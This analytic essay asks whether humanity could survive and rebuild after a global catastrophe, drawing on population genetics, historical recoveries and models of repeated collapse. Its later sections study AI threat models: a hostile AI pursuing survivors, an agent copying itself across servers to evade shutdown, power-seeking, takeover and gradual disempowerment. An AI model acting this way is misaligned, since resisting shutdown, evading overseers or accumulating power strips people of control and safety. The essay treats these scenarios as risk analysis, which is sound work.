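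If 99.99% of people died, supplies would spoil before the 800,000 survivors could use them up. The danger is that survivors would live too far apart to form a minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez puts this at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes, so scattered bands of 10 would have to find one another. Rodriguez roughly calculates that each band would need to search an area about the size of an English county to meet another, and fires, roads and water sources would help. Bands might avoid strangers for fear of disease, but probably not for a whole generation.

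A smaller group would not necessarily die out. Rodriguez notes that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew quickly.

Past expeditions give some reason for pessimism. In the 19th century, more than 100 fit and well-supplied members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that survivors of a collapse would have tools, books and local farmers to learn from. A survival handbook Rodriguez checked contained almost all the knowledge that several such expeditions lacked.

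Rodriguez estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not when between 99.999% and 99.9999% of people have died, which leaves between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. These are personal judgments, and Rodriguez spent only about an hour on some of the questions behind them. They still help show how much worse than a "90% catastrophe" a disaster would have to be to make extinction likely. If 90% of people died, 99.99% of those remaining would also have to die before only 80,000 were left.

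### Why the number of groups matters

Part of Rodriguez's case is a calculation. If there are n separate groups of survivors, and each has a probability p of dying out, the chance that they all die out is

P(extinction) = pⁿ

This holds only if each group's survival is independent of the others'. The 800,000 survivors could form 800 groups of 1,000 or 80 groups of 10,000. If each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000, with 800 groups, and 0.99⁸⁰, or 45%, with 80 groups. Rodriguez thinks 99% is too pessimistic for groups of 10,000 and would go no higher than 90%. At 90%, the chance of extinction with 80 groups falls from 45% to about 1 in 5,000.

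These numbers are small because the calculation assumes that the groups' risks are independent. Rodriguez warns that it underestimates the risk if the groups share dangers. For example, a worldwide change in climate affects every group, while droughts and epidemics usually affect one region.

To allow for this, suppose there is a probability c that one shared cause kills every group. If it doesn't, each group still has an independent 99% chance of dying out. Then

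P(extinction) = c + (1 − c) × 0.99ⁿ

| Chance of a fatal shared cause (c) | 80 groups | 800 groups | 8,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.8% | 0.03% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 44.8% | 0.13% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 45.3% | 1.03% | 1% |
| 10% | 50.3% | 10.03% | 10% |

With 800 groups, the shared cause makes up most of the risk once c exceeds about 1 in 3,000. With 8,000 groups, it makes up almost all of the risk. Adding groups or bunkers protects against separate misfortunes but does not reduce c. With only 80 groups, a small c adds little to the risk, because the groups would probably all die out anyway.

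A 99% chance of dying out for each group can hide a cause that all the groups share. Someone might arrive at that figure by assuming a 50% chance that the ruined world can't support anyone and, if it can, a 98% chance that each group dies out independently. The chance that all 800 die out is then about 50%, not the 1 in 3,000 that the simple formula gives. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to ask whether the 99% reflects bad luck that varies from place to place or doubt about conditions that all the survivors would face.

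### Whether AI could cause extinction

Most disasters that AI might help cause would end and leave scattered survivors. A cyberattack on power grids could lead to a famine, but the attack would not target farming villages that never had electricity. An AI system that set out to kill everyone, however, could look for survivors and change its methods when one failed, so all the groups would face the same threat. Such a system would add to c in the formula.

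Several disasters together could also act as a shared cause. Suppose three unrelated disasters each kill 99% of people. Any one alone would leave 80 million survivors. If surviving one makes no difference to a person's chance of surviving the others, all three together would leave one person in a million, or 8,000 people. Rodriguez thinks extinction is more likely than not with that few survivors. The real number might be higher, because people on a remote island could escape all three, or lower, if the first disaster left people less able to cope with the next.

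The most detailed skeptical analysis is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. According to The Sociable, its researchers considered whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. One of them, Michael Vermeer, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would be harder than many people assume. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the analysis found that extinction is possible but extremely difficult to bring about, and that pandemics are a greater threat than nuclear war or climate change.

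That ranking fits Rodriguez's reasoning. Weapons and cold affect some places much more than others, while a disease can travel with people. But it would still have to reach isolated groups, and travel would slow as people died or hid.

The Sociable reports that RAND's researchers thought AI could cause great devastation if someone programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. AI systems have become much more capable since May 2025, so RAND's view of their abilities then is less relevant now, but the difficulty of reaching every survivor has changed much less.

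The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the analysis starts too late. It argues that once people have permanently lost control to an AI system, the system would have no need to hurry or to kill everyone in one event. If it had even a 1% chance each year of eliminating the remaining people, humanity would have only about a 5% chance of lasting 300 years.

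This argument is a good reply to the claim that survivors of the first attack would be safe. But it assumes that the loss of control is permanent, that the system keeps working, and that it keeps trying to kill people or acting in ways that kill them. A system that already controlled the world might have little reason to kill people who could not threaten it. The argument therefore shifts the disagreement from how an AI system could kill everyone to how likely people are to lose control permanently and what the system would do then.

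Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophe could come from misaligned AI systems, harmful use by people, organizational failures or competition to deploy AI, and that these causes can interact. For example, a company might remove a safeguard to keep up with a rival and leave a misaligned system with access to equipment that people need to survive. Extinction could result without any hatred of humans, though the severity of a catastrophe would depend partly on whether people could still recover. Combinations of causes are a reason not to judge the total risk by studying each cause alone, but nobody has shown how likely they are to kill everyone.

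Extinction could also happen gradually. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* says that extinction could follow quickly from a rogue AI system or slowly as people lose influence, and could be more likely than not. This is one researcher's judgment, not a model result. In the slow case, people might lose land, energy or food to uses that AI systems value more, with no single disaster for survivors to recover from. Rodriguez's case for survival depends on people having somewhere to farm, so it would be much less reassuring here.

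Some people expect AI to make extinction less likely. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalog of arguments about AI risk, lists 20 optimistic lines of reasoning on this question and 16 pessimistic ones. The most common optimistic one is that superintelligent AI could solve problems that threaten humanity and that people can't solve alone. Others are that AI could carry life beyond Earth and that surviving threats makes a civilization more resilient. The counts include every line of reasoning the speakers gave, whether or not it is right.

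The optimists' first argument applies to c, because pandemics and nuclear war also contribute to it, and AI could reduce their share while adding one of its own. If other causes gave a 1% chance of extinction over some period, and AI halved that but added a 2% chance of its own, the total would rise from 1% to about 2.5%. If AI added only 0.1%, the total would fall to about 0.6%. Nobody has measured either effect. A settlement on another planet would help only against causes that could not reach it, and a hostile AI system might be able to follow people there.

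## How long rebuilding would take, and whether it would happen

If some people survive a collapse, the lasting harm depends on what they and their descendants rebuild. Population, industry and decent government can each recover without the others. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the 14th century. The population took about two centuries to recover, but the plague did little to slow technological development. Rome lost most of its people around the fall of the Western Empire in the fifth century and did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s, when Italy had factories and railways but was ruled by a fascist dictatorship.

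### Regrowing the population

If a population grows at a steady rate g, the time it needs to get back to 8 billion is

t = ln(8 billion / survivors) / g

Japan's unusually long population records suggest two values for g. According to figures in Davis and Weinstein (2002), *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, the population grew by about 0.2% a year between 725 and 1721, when most people farmed, and by about 1% a year between 1872 and 1998, as Japan industrialized.

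| Survivors | Years to reach 8 billion at 0.2% a year | At 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 350 | 70 |
| 800 million | 1,150 | 230 |
| 80 million | 2,300 | 460 |
| 800,000 | 4,600 | 920 |

Real population growth would be less regular. Japan's population fell slightly between 1721 and 1798, which historians attribute to famine, infanticide and birth control. Which column applies depends largely on whether industry returns. Industry could return long before the population recovered, because only about a billion people were alive when it first developed.

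### Population declines over 30,000 years

The longest record of how populations recover comes from radiocarbon dating. If archaeologists find many dated remains from one century in a region and few from the next, the population probably fell. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) combined radiocarbon data from 16 regions, spanning 30,000 years. It fitted a growth curve to each region's data and found 154 periods when activity was significantly below the curve.

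Half of these declines lasted less than about a century. About 31% lasted 50 years or less, another 31% lasted 100 to 500 years, and 19% lasted longer. One decline in the Near East took 2,070 years just to reach its lowest point.

It is easy to mistake these durations for recovery times. A decline ended when activity was no longer significantly below the growth curve, and in 86% of cases activity was then still lower than before the decline began. Riris and colleagues measured the recovery with

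resilience = 2L / (L + G) − 1

where L is the size of the fall and G is the gap that remained at the end. A score of 1 is a full recovery and 0 is none. The median was 0.64. With that score, a population index that fell from 100 to 40 would be back at about 87 when the decline ended. Another decline often began before the index had regained the rest.

Places that declined more often tended to lose less each time and recover more fully. Riris and colleagues speculate that survivors learned from each crisis and passed the knowledge on. If so, industrial society might recover slowly from a worldwide collapse, because it has never had to recover from one before.

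That inference is weak, partly because of how the study measured frequency. It divided each decline's place in its region's sequence by the decline's length, so shorter declines automatically scored as more frequent. Short declines also have less time to become deep, so part of the relationship may come from the measure itself. The study also left out regions with no reported declines, which might have been the most resilient.

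### From farming villages to complex states

A population can recover without rebuilding cities or governments. Wand and Hoyer (2022), in *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*, estimated how long such things took to develop the first time. They used Seshat, a database that describes past societies at 100-year intervals, and a single index of complexity that combines nine features, such as a society's size, its layers of administration and its use of money. They lined up the regions by the date when each crossed the same threshold of complexity, and then fitted one S-shaped curve to all of them:

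complexity = b + a / (1 + e^(−c(t − d)))

Here b is the low plateau where societies start, a + b is the high plateau they reach, c sets how steep the rise is, and d is its midpoint.

The rise took about 2,500 years. This estimate depends on where one marks the start and end of the rise, because an S-curve flattens out gradually. Marking them closer to the plateaus gives about 4,000 years. When Wand and Hoyer instead read the dates directly from each region's data, the median was 2,100 years.

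No region went through its whole development under one continuous set of institutions. Each set lasted about 500 years on average. Many regions also made part of their progress by copying a more advanced neighbor or being conquered by one. After a worldwide collapse there might be no such neighbor, although there would be ruins and libraries.

The 2,500-year figure comes only from regions that crossed the threshold. Wand and Hoyer had to drop the 12 of the database's 35 regions that never did, including every region in Oceania and Australia. The dropped regions had only about six centuries of data on average, so they may just have needed more time. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate the chance that a society would cross the threshold at all. It is also hard to check against other data. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative research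 on history, found eight quantitative works on social complexity, and six of them used the same database, Seshat.

### Bombed cities after 1945

Recovery can be much faster when the destruction is local. American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities and killed about 300,000 people. Davis and Weinstein compared the growth of 303 bombed and unbombed cities during and after the war. They estimated a coefficient that would be 0 if the losses were permanent and −1 if the cities made them up completely. It was −1.05 for growth up to 1960. When they adjusted for each city's prewar growth, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. The typical bombed city therefore regained its relative size within 15 to 20 years.

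Relative size is a city's share of the national population, so this method would have detected no damage if every city had lost half its people. About 80% of the cities were almost untouched, and even in cities with casualties, deaths averaged only 1% of residents. Most of the missing people had fled and could come home. Hiroshima is a harder test because the bomb immediately killed about a fifth of its people. The city still returned to its prewar growth trend, though a little more slowly.

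Government money for repairing war damage made little difference. In the Japanese cities with the heaviest destruction, it accounted for less than one percentage point of the 55% to 96% growth between 1947 and 1960. Japan's working farms, undamaged towns and surviving government probably helped more, as did food aid that was not tied to particular cities.

The atomic bomb destroyed almost everything within two kilometers of Hiroshima's center but did much less damage to many buildings on the outskirts. The center still recovered within five years. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* argues that people may have moved back partly because they expected others to do so. Survivors of a worldwide collapse might not expect that.

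A city can also recover on average while some of its districts lag. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports slightly worse social and economic outcomes in the harder-hit parts of Tokyo decades after the war.

### Adding the stages together

Jehn, who led the study of food trade after catastrophes, roughly estimates that it would take about 5,000 years to go from hunting and gathering to modern industry, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. This includes about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 years to reach a complex preindustrial society, and 500 years to industrialize.

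The first figure has the weakest support. Jehn interpreted the radiocarbon study as showing that most population declines took 100 to 500 years to recover from, but fewer than a third lasted that long. A population decline is also a poor proxy for the invention of farming. A review by Zeder provides better support. It found that farming took around 2,000 years to become established in the Near East. The last figure is based on the share of workers in agriculture, which began to fall slowly around 1500 and fell much faster after 1800.

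The three stages come from different societies, and Jehn acknowledges that no real society followed the whole path. The range also leaves out the time before a stage begins. Modern humans lived for nearly 200,000 years before any took up farming, so a society that fell back to foraging might stay there far longer than 8,500 years.

A fall that deep seems unlikely. Survivors would not have to domesticate wheat or cattle again, and more than a billion people already live by subsistence farming. They would also have books, hand tools and scrap metal. Jehn's stages are therefore more useful separately, because they show how much the estimate depends on where the fall stops:

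| What survivors still have | What remains to be done | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Only hunting and gathering | All three stages | 5,000 years |
| Farming villages | Complex society, then industry | 3,000 years |
| Towns, trade and government, but no industry | Industry | 500 years |
| Industry in some countries | The other countries catch up | 50 years |

The last row uses China, where the share of workers in agriculture fell from about 80% to 25% in 50 years. Jehn thinks survivors of a worldwide collapse would need closer to 500 years, because China could draw on the technology of countries that had already industrialized. This may be too pessimistic, since Europeans spent much of their 500-year transition working out things that are now in school textbooks.

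Textbooks have limits, though. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) points out that knowing what a bicycle is is different from knowing how to ride one. A survivor with a steelmaking manual might still ruin many batches before making a usable beam. Later generations might also be unable to read the manual, or not know it exists.

### Industry without easy coal

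The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that industry would probably return even if 99% of people died. The 80 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have machines to take apart and copy, and probably some engineers and chemists among them. He expects the return to today's level to take centuries rather than millennia. Rodriguez's case for survival also relies on the tools and books that a collapse would leave behind.

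Energy is a bigger obstacle than knowledge. In an essay quoted in No Tech Magazine's *Can We Reboot Civilisation Without Fossil Fuels?* (2015), Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilization, asks whether progress would have stopped in the 18th century if the Earth had never had coal or oil. Another passage, in Gizmodo's *Could Post-Apocalyptic Humans Reboot Civilization Without Fossil Fuels?*, notes that people tend to think first of fuel for vehicles. But industry also needs intense heat to smelt metal and make glass, concrete and fertilizer, and most of that heat comes from fossil fuels.

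Dartnell's answer to whether civilization could be rebuilt was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult", according to the Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*. The best chance would be to burn wood for heat and generate electricity from renewable sources.

People have already burned much of the coal that was easiest to reach, so survivors might have to dig deeper with worse tools. MacAskill expects that solar panels and modern wind turbines would be too hard to make at first, so survivors would start with coal. This is one of his reasons for wanting to leave the remaining accessible coal in the ground. Metal is less of a problem. Miners have used up many of the best ores, but much of the metal is now in bridges, cars and pipes, and a blacksmith can reuse it.

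Wood might meet more of the need for fuel than it did in the 18th century. With 80 million survivors, each person would have 100 times as much land as now, and much of it could grow fuel. But wood is bulky to move without engines, and as the population grew, farms would compete with woodland for space. A few ironworks and glassmakers could probably run on charcoal, but it is much less certain that an economy could use it to make enough steel and cement for dams and power grids.

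The climate could also make rebuilding harder. Farming began only after the last ice age, when the climate became warmer and more stable, and some researchers think the earlier climate had prevented it. Human activity is now changing the climate again. If harvests became less reliable, more people would have to farm and fewer could work in mines or workshops.

The Industrial Revolution arguably began only once, in Britain, but that is weak evidence about how long survivors would have to wait for another. Doubters also point out that complex preindustrial societies arose independently in China, the Americas and elsewhere, so industrialization could have been a lucky accident. But it spread so quickly that other regions had little time to start it independently. Suppose ten regions were each capable of it. The first would start after about 95 years on average if each had a 10% chance per century,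 and after about 1,000 years if each had a 1% chance. In both cases the others would probably copy the first, and historians would see a single beginning.

Some inventions also came late because nobody had thought of them. Europeans, for example, could have built wheelbarrows long before they did. Survivors would know that engines and electric motors are possible, which would remove this cause of delay even if no manuals survived.

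### What kind of society would return

Industry could recover under a government that few people today would want to live under. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery and existential risk in *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both possible but unlikely. Belfield considers it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they could be much worse than today's.

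An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that after a collapse, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving, survivors have an 80% chance of rebuilding industry, and the rebuilt society has a 70% chance of having decent institutions. The chance of all three is 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 55%, which leaves a 45% chance of failure. Counting only survival and industry would put the chance of failure at 21%. The 45% figure measures permanent loss only if the bad institutions last forever, and most past governments have not lasted.

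Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* questions whether the institutions that collapsed were worth restoring. Most surviving accounts of collapse come from elites, who had the most to lose. Ancient states taxed farmers heavily, fought constant wars and kept slaves. Kemp argues that their fall often left ordinary people freer and healthier, and cites evidence that people grew taller after the collapses of the Bronze Age.

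Height is an ambiguous measure. Jongman and colleagues found that people in the Roman Empire became less healthy as the population grew, even though their diet improved, probably because crowding and trade spread disease. People could therefore grow taller after a collapse because there were fewer of them, without being better off in other ways. Kemp also accepts that the fall of Rome was bad for regions that had specialized in a few products and depended on trade for everything else.

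Nearly every country now depends on trade in that way. Kemp does not expect a modern collapse to be liberating, because most people can no longer walk away and live off the land, and the survivors would inherit nuclear weapons. Kemp also finds that equality often did not last after past collapses, because hierarchies tended to reappear wherever a few people could seize and store a resource such as grain. The rise of new empires was also usually bloodier than the fall of old ones, so an industrial recovery could involve the same kind of conquest with better weapons.

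### A model of repeated collapse

A society that recovers could collapse again. Blanco and colleagues simulated this for ten imagined futures over 1,000 years. In their model, a society has a level of technology, T, and a stock of resources, R. While the society is active, T rises by a fixed amount each year and R falls by a fixed amount, δ. The society collapses when R reaches zero or when a random disaster strikes, which could include one caused by misaligned AI. After that,

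T → c × T and R → 0 at once

R → F × R₀ after D years

where R₀ is the original stock of resources. Two parameters describe the recovery: F is the share of the original resources that becomes available again, and D is the delay before the society restarts. A separate parameter, c, is the share of technology that survives.

The main result is the percentage of the 1,000 years in which the society is active, which ranges from 38% to 100% across the ten futures. The lowest figure is for "Living with the Land", a society that starts with 600 units of resources, uses 2.5 a year and faces no random disasters. Its resources last 240 years. It then waits 100 years, gets back 10% of the original stock, or 60 units, and uses them up in 24 years. This cycle repeats for the rest of the period. Direct calculation gives 384 active years, or 38%, which matches the average of the 200 simulations.

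The same arithmetic shows what happens if F or D changes:

| Share of resources restored (F) | Active time with a 100-year delay (D) | With a 50-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 48% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% |

The model's results follow directly from its inputs, and Blanco and colleagues say that the values they chose for recovery are "not based on empirical observation". The model is useful for seeing which assumptions matter most if its equations are right, but it cannot be used to test those equations because it includes no data on real recoveries.

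Blanco and colleagues found that F and the rate of resource use usually affected the results most. That ranking depends partly on the ranges they tested, which were 10% to 80% for F but only 5 to 100 years for the delay, D. Jehn estimates that rebuilding industry would take 500 years. With a delay that long, "Living with the Land" would be active 26% of the time.

The share of technology that survives, c, has almost no effect in the model, because technology there does not help people find or save resources. Blanco and colleagues suggest that seed vaults and stores of practical knowledge would raise F. But F represents resources, and stores of knowledge would more naturally raise c. The model therefore can't help settle whether surviving knowledge could make up for missing coal.

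The model also can't be used to estimate the chance that a society never recovers, because every collapse in it ends after the delay, when resources return and growth resumes.

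## When the cause of the disaster is still present

Nearly all of these recovery estimates assume that the disaster ends and survivors then rebuild without opposition. American bombers stopped attacking Japanese cities in 1945. In Rodriguez's scenario, survivors face cold and hunger, but the war that blocked the sunlight is over. In Blanco and colleagues' model, resources come back after a fixed delay even if misaligned AI caused the collapse. This assumption is reasonable for an earthquake, but not for an AI system that is still running or a dictatorship that still controls one.

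Rulers who took power with AI, or an AI system acting alone, might benefit from keeping people weak. The rulers would have reason to fear a rebuilt army or a free press. The argument about an AI system, which Kasirzadeh (2024) traces to Bostrom in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, is that almost any final goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and acquires resources. Survivors who restarted a power grid would compete with such a system for electricity, and if they rebuilt a computer industry, they might learn how to shut the system down. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a capable AI system need not seek power or resist people who intervene, and that whether it does depends on the system and its constraints.

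### Rebuilding against opposition

Suppose survivors need T uninterrupted years to rebuild, and each year there is a chance h that an opponent destroys everything they have rebuilt. They then start again. The average time until they finish is

((1 − h)^−T − 1) / h

Two of the rebuilding times from the previous section, 50 and 500 years, give these results:

| Chance of destruction each year (h) | If rebuilding takes 50 years | If rebuilding takes 500 years |
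|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 years | 500 years |
| 0.1% | 51 years | 650 years |
| 1% | 65 years | 15,000 years |
| 5% | 240 years | 3 trillion years |

A 1% chance each year adds only 15 years to the short recovery but makes the long one 30 times longer. At 5%, the long recovery would in practice never happen. Tools and knowledge that shorten rebuilding are therefore worth much more against an active opponent than after a disaster that has ended.

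A real opponent would choose when to attack rather than strike at random. It could ignore farming villages and attack only when survivors were close to becoming a threat, which would be worse than the table suggests. But h could also fall over time. An AI system needs electricity, chips and repairs, and if its machines wore out faster than it could replace them, survivors would only have to outlast it. An estimate of recoverability therefore has to include how long the cause would last. Stix and colleagues could have recorded this on their persistence axis, but they used it for dollar costs.

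### Definitions that decide the answer

The main question about recovering from a loss of control is whether people could regain control, and some definitions settle this in advance. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the research backed by many governments, counts only cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the European Union's guide for companies that make advanced AI models, has a broader definition. It covers any case where people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if the loss is reversible.

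An AI agent might copy itself across a company's servers and keep working after engineers try to stop it. If the engineers know how to find the copies and delete the last one nine days later, the company would have lost control under the European definition, but probably not under the report's, because the engineers could always see a way to regain it.

The choice of definition affects any estimate that multiplies a probability by a severity. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people lose control of a powerful AI system in the broad sense, and that they never regain it in 30% of those cases. The probability of permanent loss is then 3%. The narrow definition gives the same result if "no clear path" turns out to mean permanent, because the chance of losing control is 3% and the chance of never regaining it is 100%. Mixing the definitions produces errors: multiplying the broad 10% by the narrow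 100% gives 10%, more than three times too high, while multiplying the narrow 3% by the broad 30% gives 0.9%.

The narrow definition also makes comparisons between threats less reliable. Loss of control will almost automatically look more severe than a pandemic, because the definition leaves out the cases that people could easily fix and nobody has defined "pandemic" in the same way. Even the narrow definition doesn't quite guarantee permanence. People may later find a way back that they could not see at first, or believe in one that doesn't exist, as in Greaves's secret lock-in.

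The broad definition is more useful for supervising companies. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the European code requires companies always to assess loss of control, along with three other risks, and to estimate its likelihood and severity. Under the broad definition, a company can count nine-day failures and learn from them, whereas if it counted only cases with no clear way to regain control, it might have nothing to learn from until it was too late.

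### Prevention and recovery in a failure-mode analysis

Sienicki and Sienicki's October 2026 paper examines how an AI failure could grow into a permanent loss, and which barriers would have to fail along the way. Sienicki and Sienicki consider three endpoints:

- **Extinction.** No living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- **Irreversible civilizational collapse.** People may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilization. A rebuilt one would not have to resemble today's.
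- **Permanent disempowerment.** People permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilization is going, along with any realistic way to regain it. They could still be numerous and rich.

The paper separates preventing a catastrophe from avoiding these endpoints once one has happened:

P(endpoint) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(endpoint without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if a catastrophe occurs. Testing, monitoring and limits on what an AI system can access reduce the probability of a catastrophe. Independent backups and people who can work without AI raise Q. The same agency may handle both prevention and recovery, so a failure that disables it could make a catastrophe more likely and recovery less likely.

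Q has to cover all three endpoints together, and it can't be calculated from separate estimates for each one alone. With a 90% chance of avoiding each endpoint, people would have a 73% chance of avoiding all three if the endpoints were independent, 90% if the endpoints always occurred together, and 70% if no two ever did.

Sienicki and Sienicki want anyone who calls a loss permanent to explain why every realistic means of recovery would keep failing. A 5% chance of recovery doesn't make a collapse irreversible, because recovery might still happen. A century without recovery doesn't prove it either, since people might recover later. An opponent that keeps destroying what people rebuild would be one such explanation, provided that someone could also explain why the opponent would last.

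They also warn against judging a safeguard by Q alone. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a recoverable catastrophe and a 2% chance of an unrecoverable one, so Q is 80%. A new safeguard cuts the first to 4% and the second to 1.5%. Q falls to 73% even though permanent loss has become less likely, because the safeguard cuts the chance of a recoverable catastrophe by half and the chance of an unrecoverable one by only a quarter.

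Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities. Their equations are accounting rules and can't show whether AI catastrophes are harder to recover from than others.

### Seizing power and keeping it

A small group that seized a state with AI might kill few people and still rule permanently. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains that even totalitarian states have so far needed people to staff their police and armies, and those people can refuse orders or let someone else overthrow the government. Rulers also need taxpayers and fear revolts. Automated forces would not refuse orders, and AI surveillance might detect a protest before it began. Governments that live on oil money are a partial precedent, because they depend less on taxes and so can buy the loyalty of soldiers and elites and give less attention to everyone else.

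Kulveit and colleagues think that even very harmful regimes eventually fell because they still depended on the people they harmed. They think AI could end that dependence, so the fall of past regimes may offer less hope than it seems to.

Other countries are a better reason to expect that a takeover would be reversed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that different laws and institutions will lead the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways. A takeover in one of them would then not automatically spread to the others, which could shelter its opponents or defeat it. They could not reverse it if one group controlled all the major powers, or if its AI gave it an overwhelming military lead. The rulers might also turn on one another, since whoever controls the automated police can use them against colleagues,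 but such a coup would replace the rulers without returning any power to the public.

### Lock-in

Lock-in can also preserve values or rules without a dictator to defend them. Jedlička describes a weaker, technological kind, in which a choice becomes hard to reverse, even if it wasn't the best one, because everyone has coordinated around it and spent money on it. AI developers' early decisions about training data and rules of behavior could similarly pass from each model to its successors. If those models later helped to run schools and courts and to train new models, people who wanted different rules would need the cooperation of the systems they were trying to change.

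Railway history gives some reason to think that entrenched choices can still be changed. Before the Civil War, the United States had more than twenty incompatible track gauges, and every railway had paid for track and trains that fitted its own gauge. Jedlička credits the Union's victory with speeding up the adoption of a single standard. A political upheaval can therefore undo an arrangement that was too expensive to change in ordinary times. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system trained to protect certain values might try to resist being replaced, unlike railway track.

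### Gradual disempowerment

In the third route, people lose influence without anyone seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on them. Workers have received about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of it. If AI does most of the work, people lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what companies produce. Strikes no longer hurt employers, and governments that tax AI profits have less need for a healthy and educated public.

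Competition would keep AI replacing people even if nobody wanted it to, because companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. Remedies for one part of the problem can also worsen another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, for example, it gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. Economic output could grow throughout, and nobody would have to die at first, but in the extreme case many people eventually couldn't afford necessities.

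Jedlička objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them and organize. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters have bargained for rules on AI. Many of the workers AI displaces are highly skilled, which may help them organize.

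This is good evidence that people would resist, but weaker evidence that they could reverse a completed loss. A strike works while employers still need the strikers. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, and expects people whose incomes depend on AI to form a powerful bloc to defend it. A country that kept people in charge could show others a way back, but only if it remained rich and secure. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much a country or company would lose by keeping people involved. Voters could insist on it for generations if the loss is small, but if it is large, the countries and companies that keep people involved would fall behind, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to be displaced.

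### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh divides existential risks from AI into decisive and accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a large, abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk is a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse.

In the most important case, a feedback loop prevents reversal. The system acquires computing power, becomes more capable, and uses its new abilities to acquire more computing power. A population of predators shrinks when it runs out of prey, but Kasirzadeh sees no similar limit on a system with access to factories and power grids everywhere. That access is an assumption, and a reversal would most likely start with denying it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can disconnect a model that runs on known equipment,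 and that intelligence achieves little without resources and permission to act. People could break the loop by cutting off the system's supplies before it could provide its own. After that, they would probably have few chances to stop it.

A scenario set in 2040 illustrates the accumulative case. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed trust, and governments watch everyone. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts become larger wars. Society can't recover because each problem makes the others harder to fix. For example, officials struggle to restore order because years of disinformation have divided the public.

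Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without permanent damage to humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is evidence that a shock can spread worldwide quickly, but it isn't evidence that the effects would be permanent. In the 2040 story, nothing keeps attacking the survivors after the wars end, so the rebuilding times in the previous section would apply. The blackouts would also cut power to many of the surveillance and manipulation systems that had weakened society. Gradual disempowerment could be harder to reverse than this much more violent collapse, because the electricity would stay on and the AI systems would keep running.

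### A 2023 attempt at numbers

One of the few attempts to put numbers on recoverability is *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in a 2023 essay contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do all economically valuable mental work as well as a human professional. If AGI arrives by 2070, the essay gives these chances of an AGI-related catastrophe:

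| | Loss of control | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

Dividing the first row by the last gives the chance of no recovery once a catastrophe has happened, which is about 63% for loss of control (5.7 / 9.1) and just over 35% for other causes (6.0 / 16.9). The essay's definition of loss of control doesn't require permanence, so the 63% is an estimate rather than a result of the definition.

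This estimate is weak, however. The 26% total came from forecasts on Metaculus, whose users gave a 38% chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be responsible if one did. Multiplying these gives 17%. The essay then divides by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070, which is correct only if every AI catastrophe happens in a world where AGI arrived by 2070.

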